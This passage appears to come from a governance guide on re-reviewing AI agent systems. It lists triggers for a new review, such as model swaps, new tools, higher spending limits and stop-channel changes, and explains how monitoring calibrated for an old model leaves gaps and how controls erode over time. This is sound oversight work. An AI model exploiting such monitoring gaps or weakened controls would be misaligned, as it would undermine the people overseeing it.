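Approval applies to the system that the reviewers examined. A new review is necessary if the company:

- changes the model or its instructions;
- gives an agent a new tool, credential or type of task;
- adds an agent, or lets existing agents start more sub-agents;
- raises a spending limit or removes a human approval;
- changes the orchestrator, gateway, identity service or stop channel;
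- has an incident, or fails a drill.

A change of model is easy to underestimate because the rest of the system stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after adding tests, monitoring and user controls. Carlucci and colleagues note that replacing a model can create a sudden gap because engineers calibrated the monitoring for the previous one. In the invoice system, a faster model might double the number of payments that go out before a stop takes effect.

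Some later reviews need to cover only what has changed. If the company adds a tool for reading delivery notes, the reviewers can trace the new paths and repeat the drills that involve them. A new gateway affects almost every path, so it requires the whole procedure.

Changes at other companies also matter. If the bank replaces its 15-minute queue with instant payments, the company loses its best chance of recovering money, even though its own staff haven't changed the system. The contract with the bank should therefore require notice of such changes, and someone at the company has to know that the notice is important.

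Some changes are too small to trigger a review on their own. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and reviewers get more work but no more time. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they tend to weaken several controls at once. The company should repeat the review every year, even if nothing on the list has happened, and compare the number and age of its exceptions with the previous year's.
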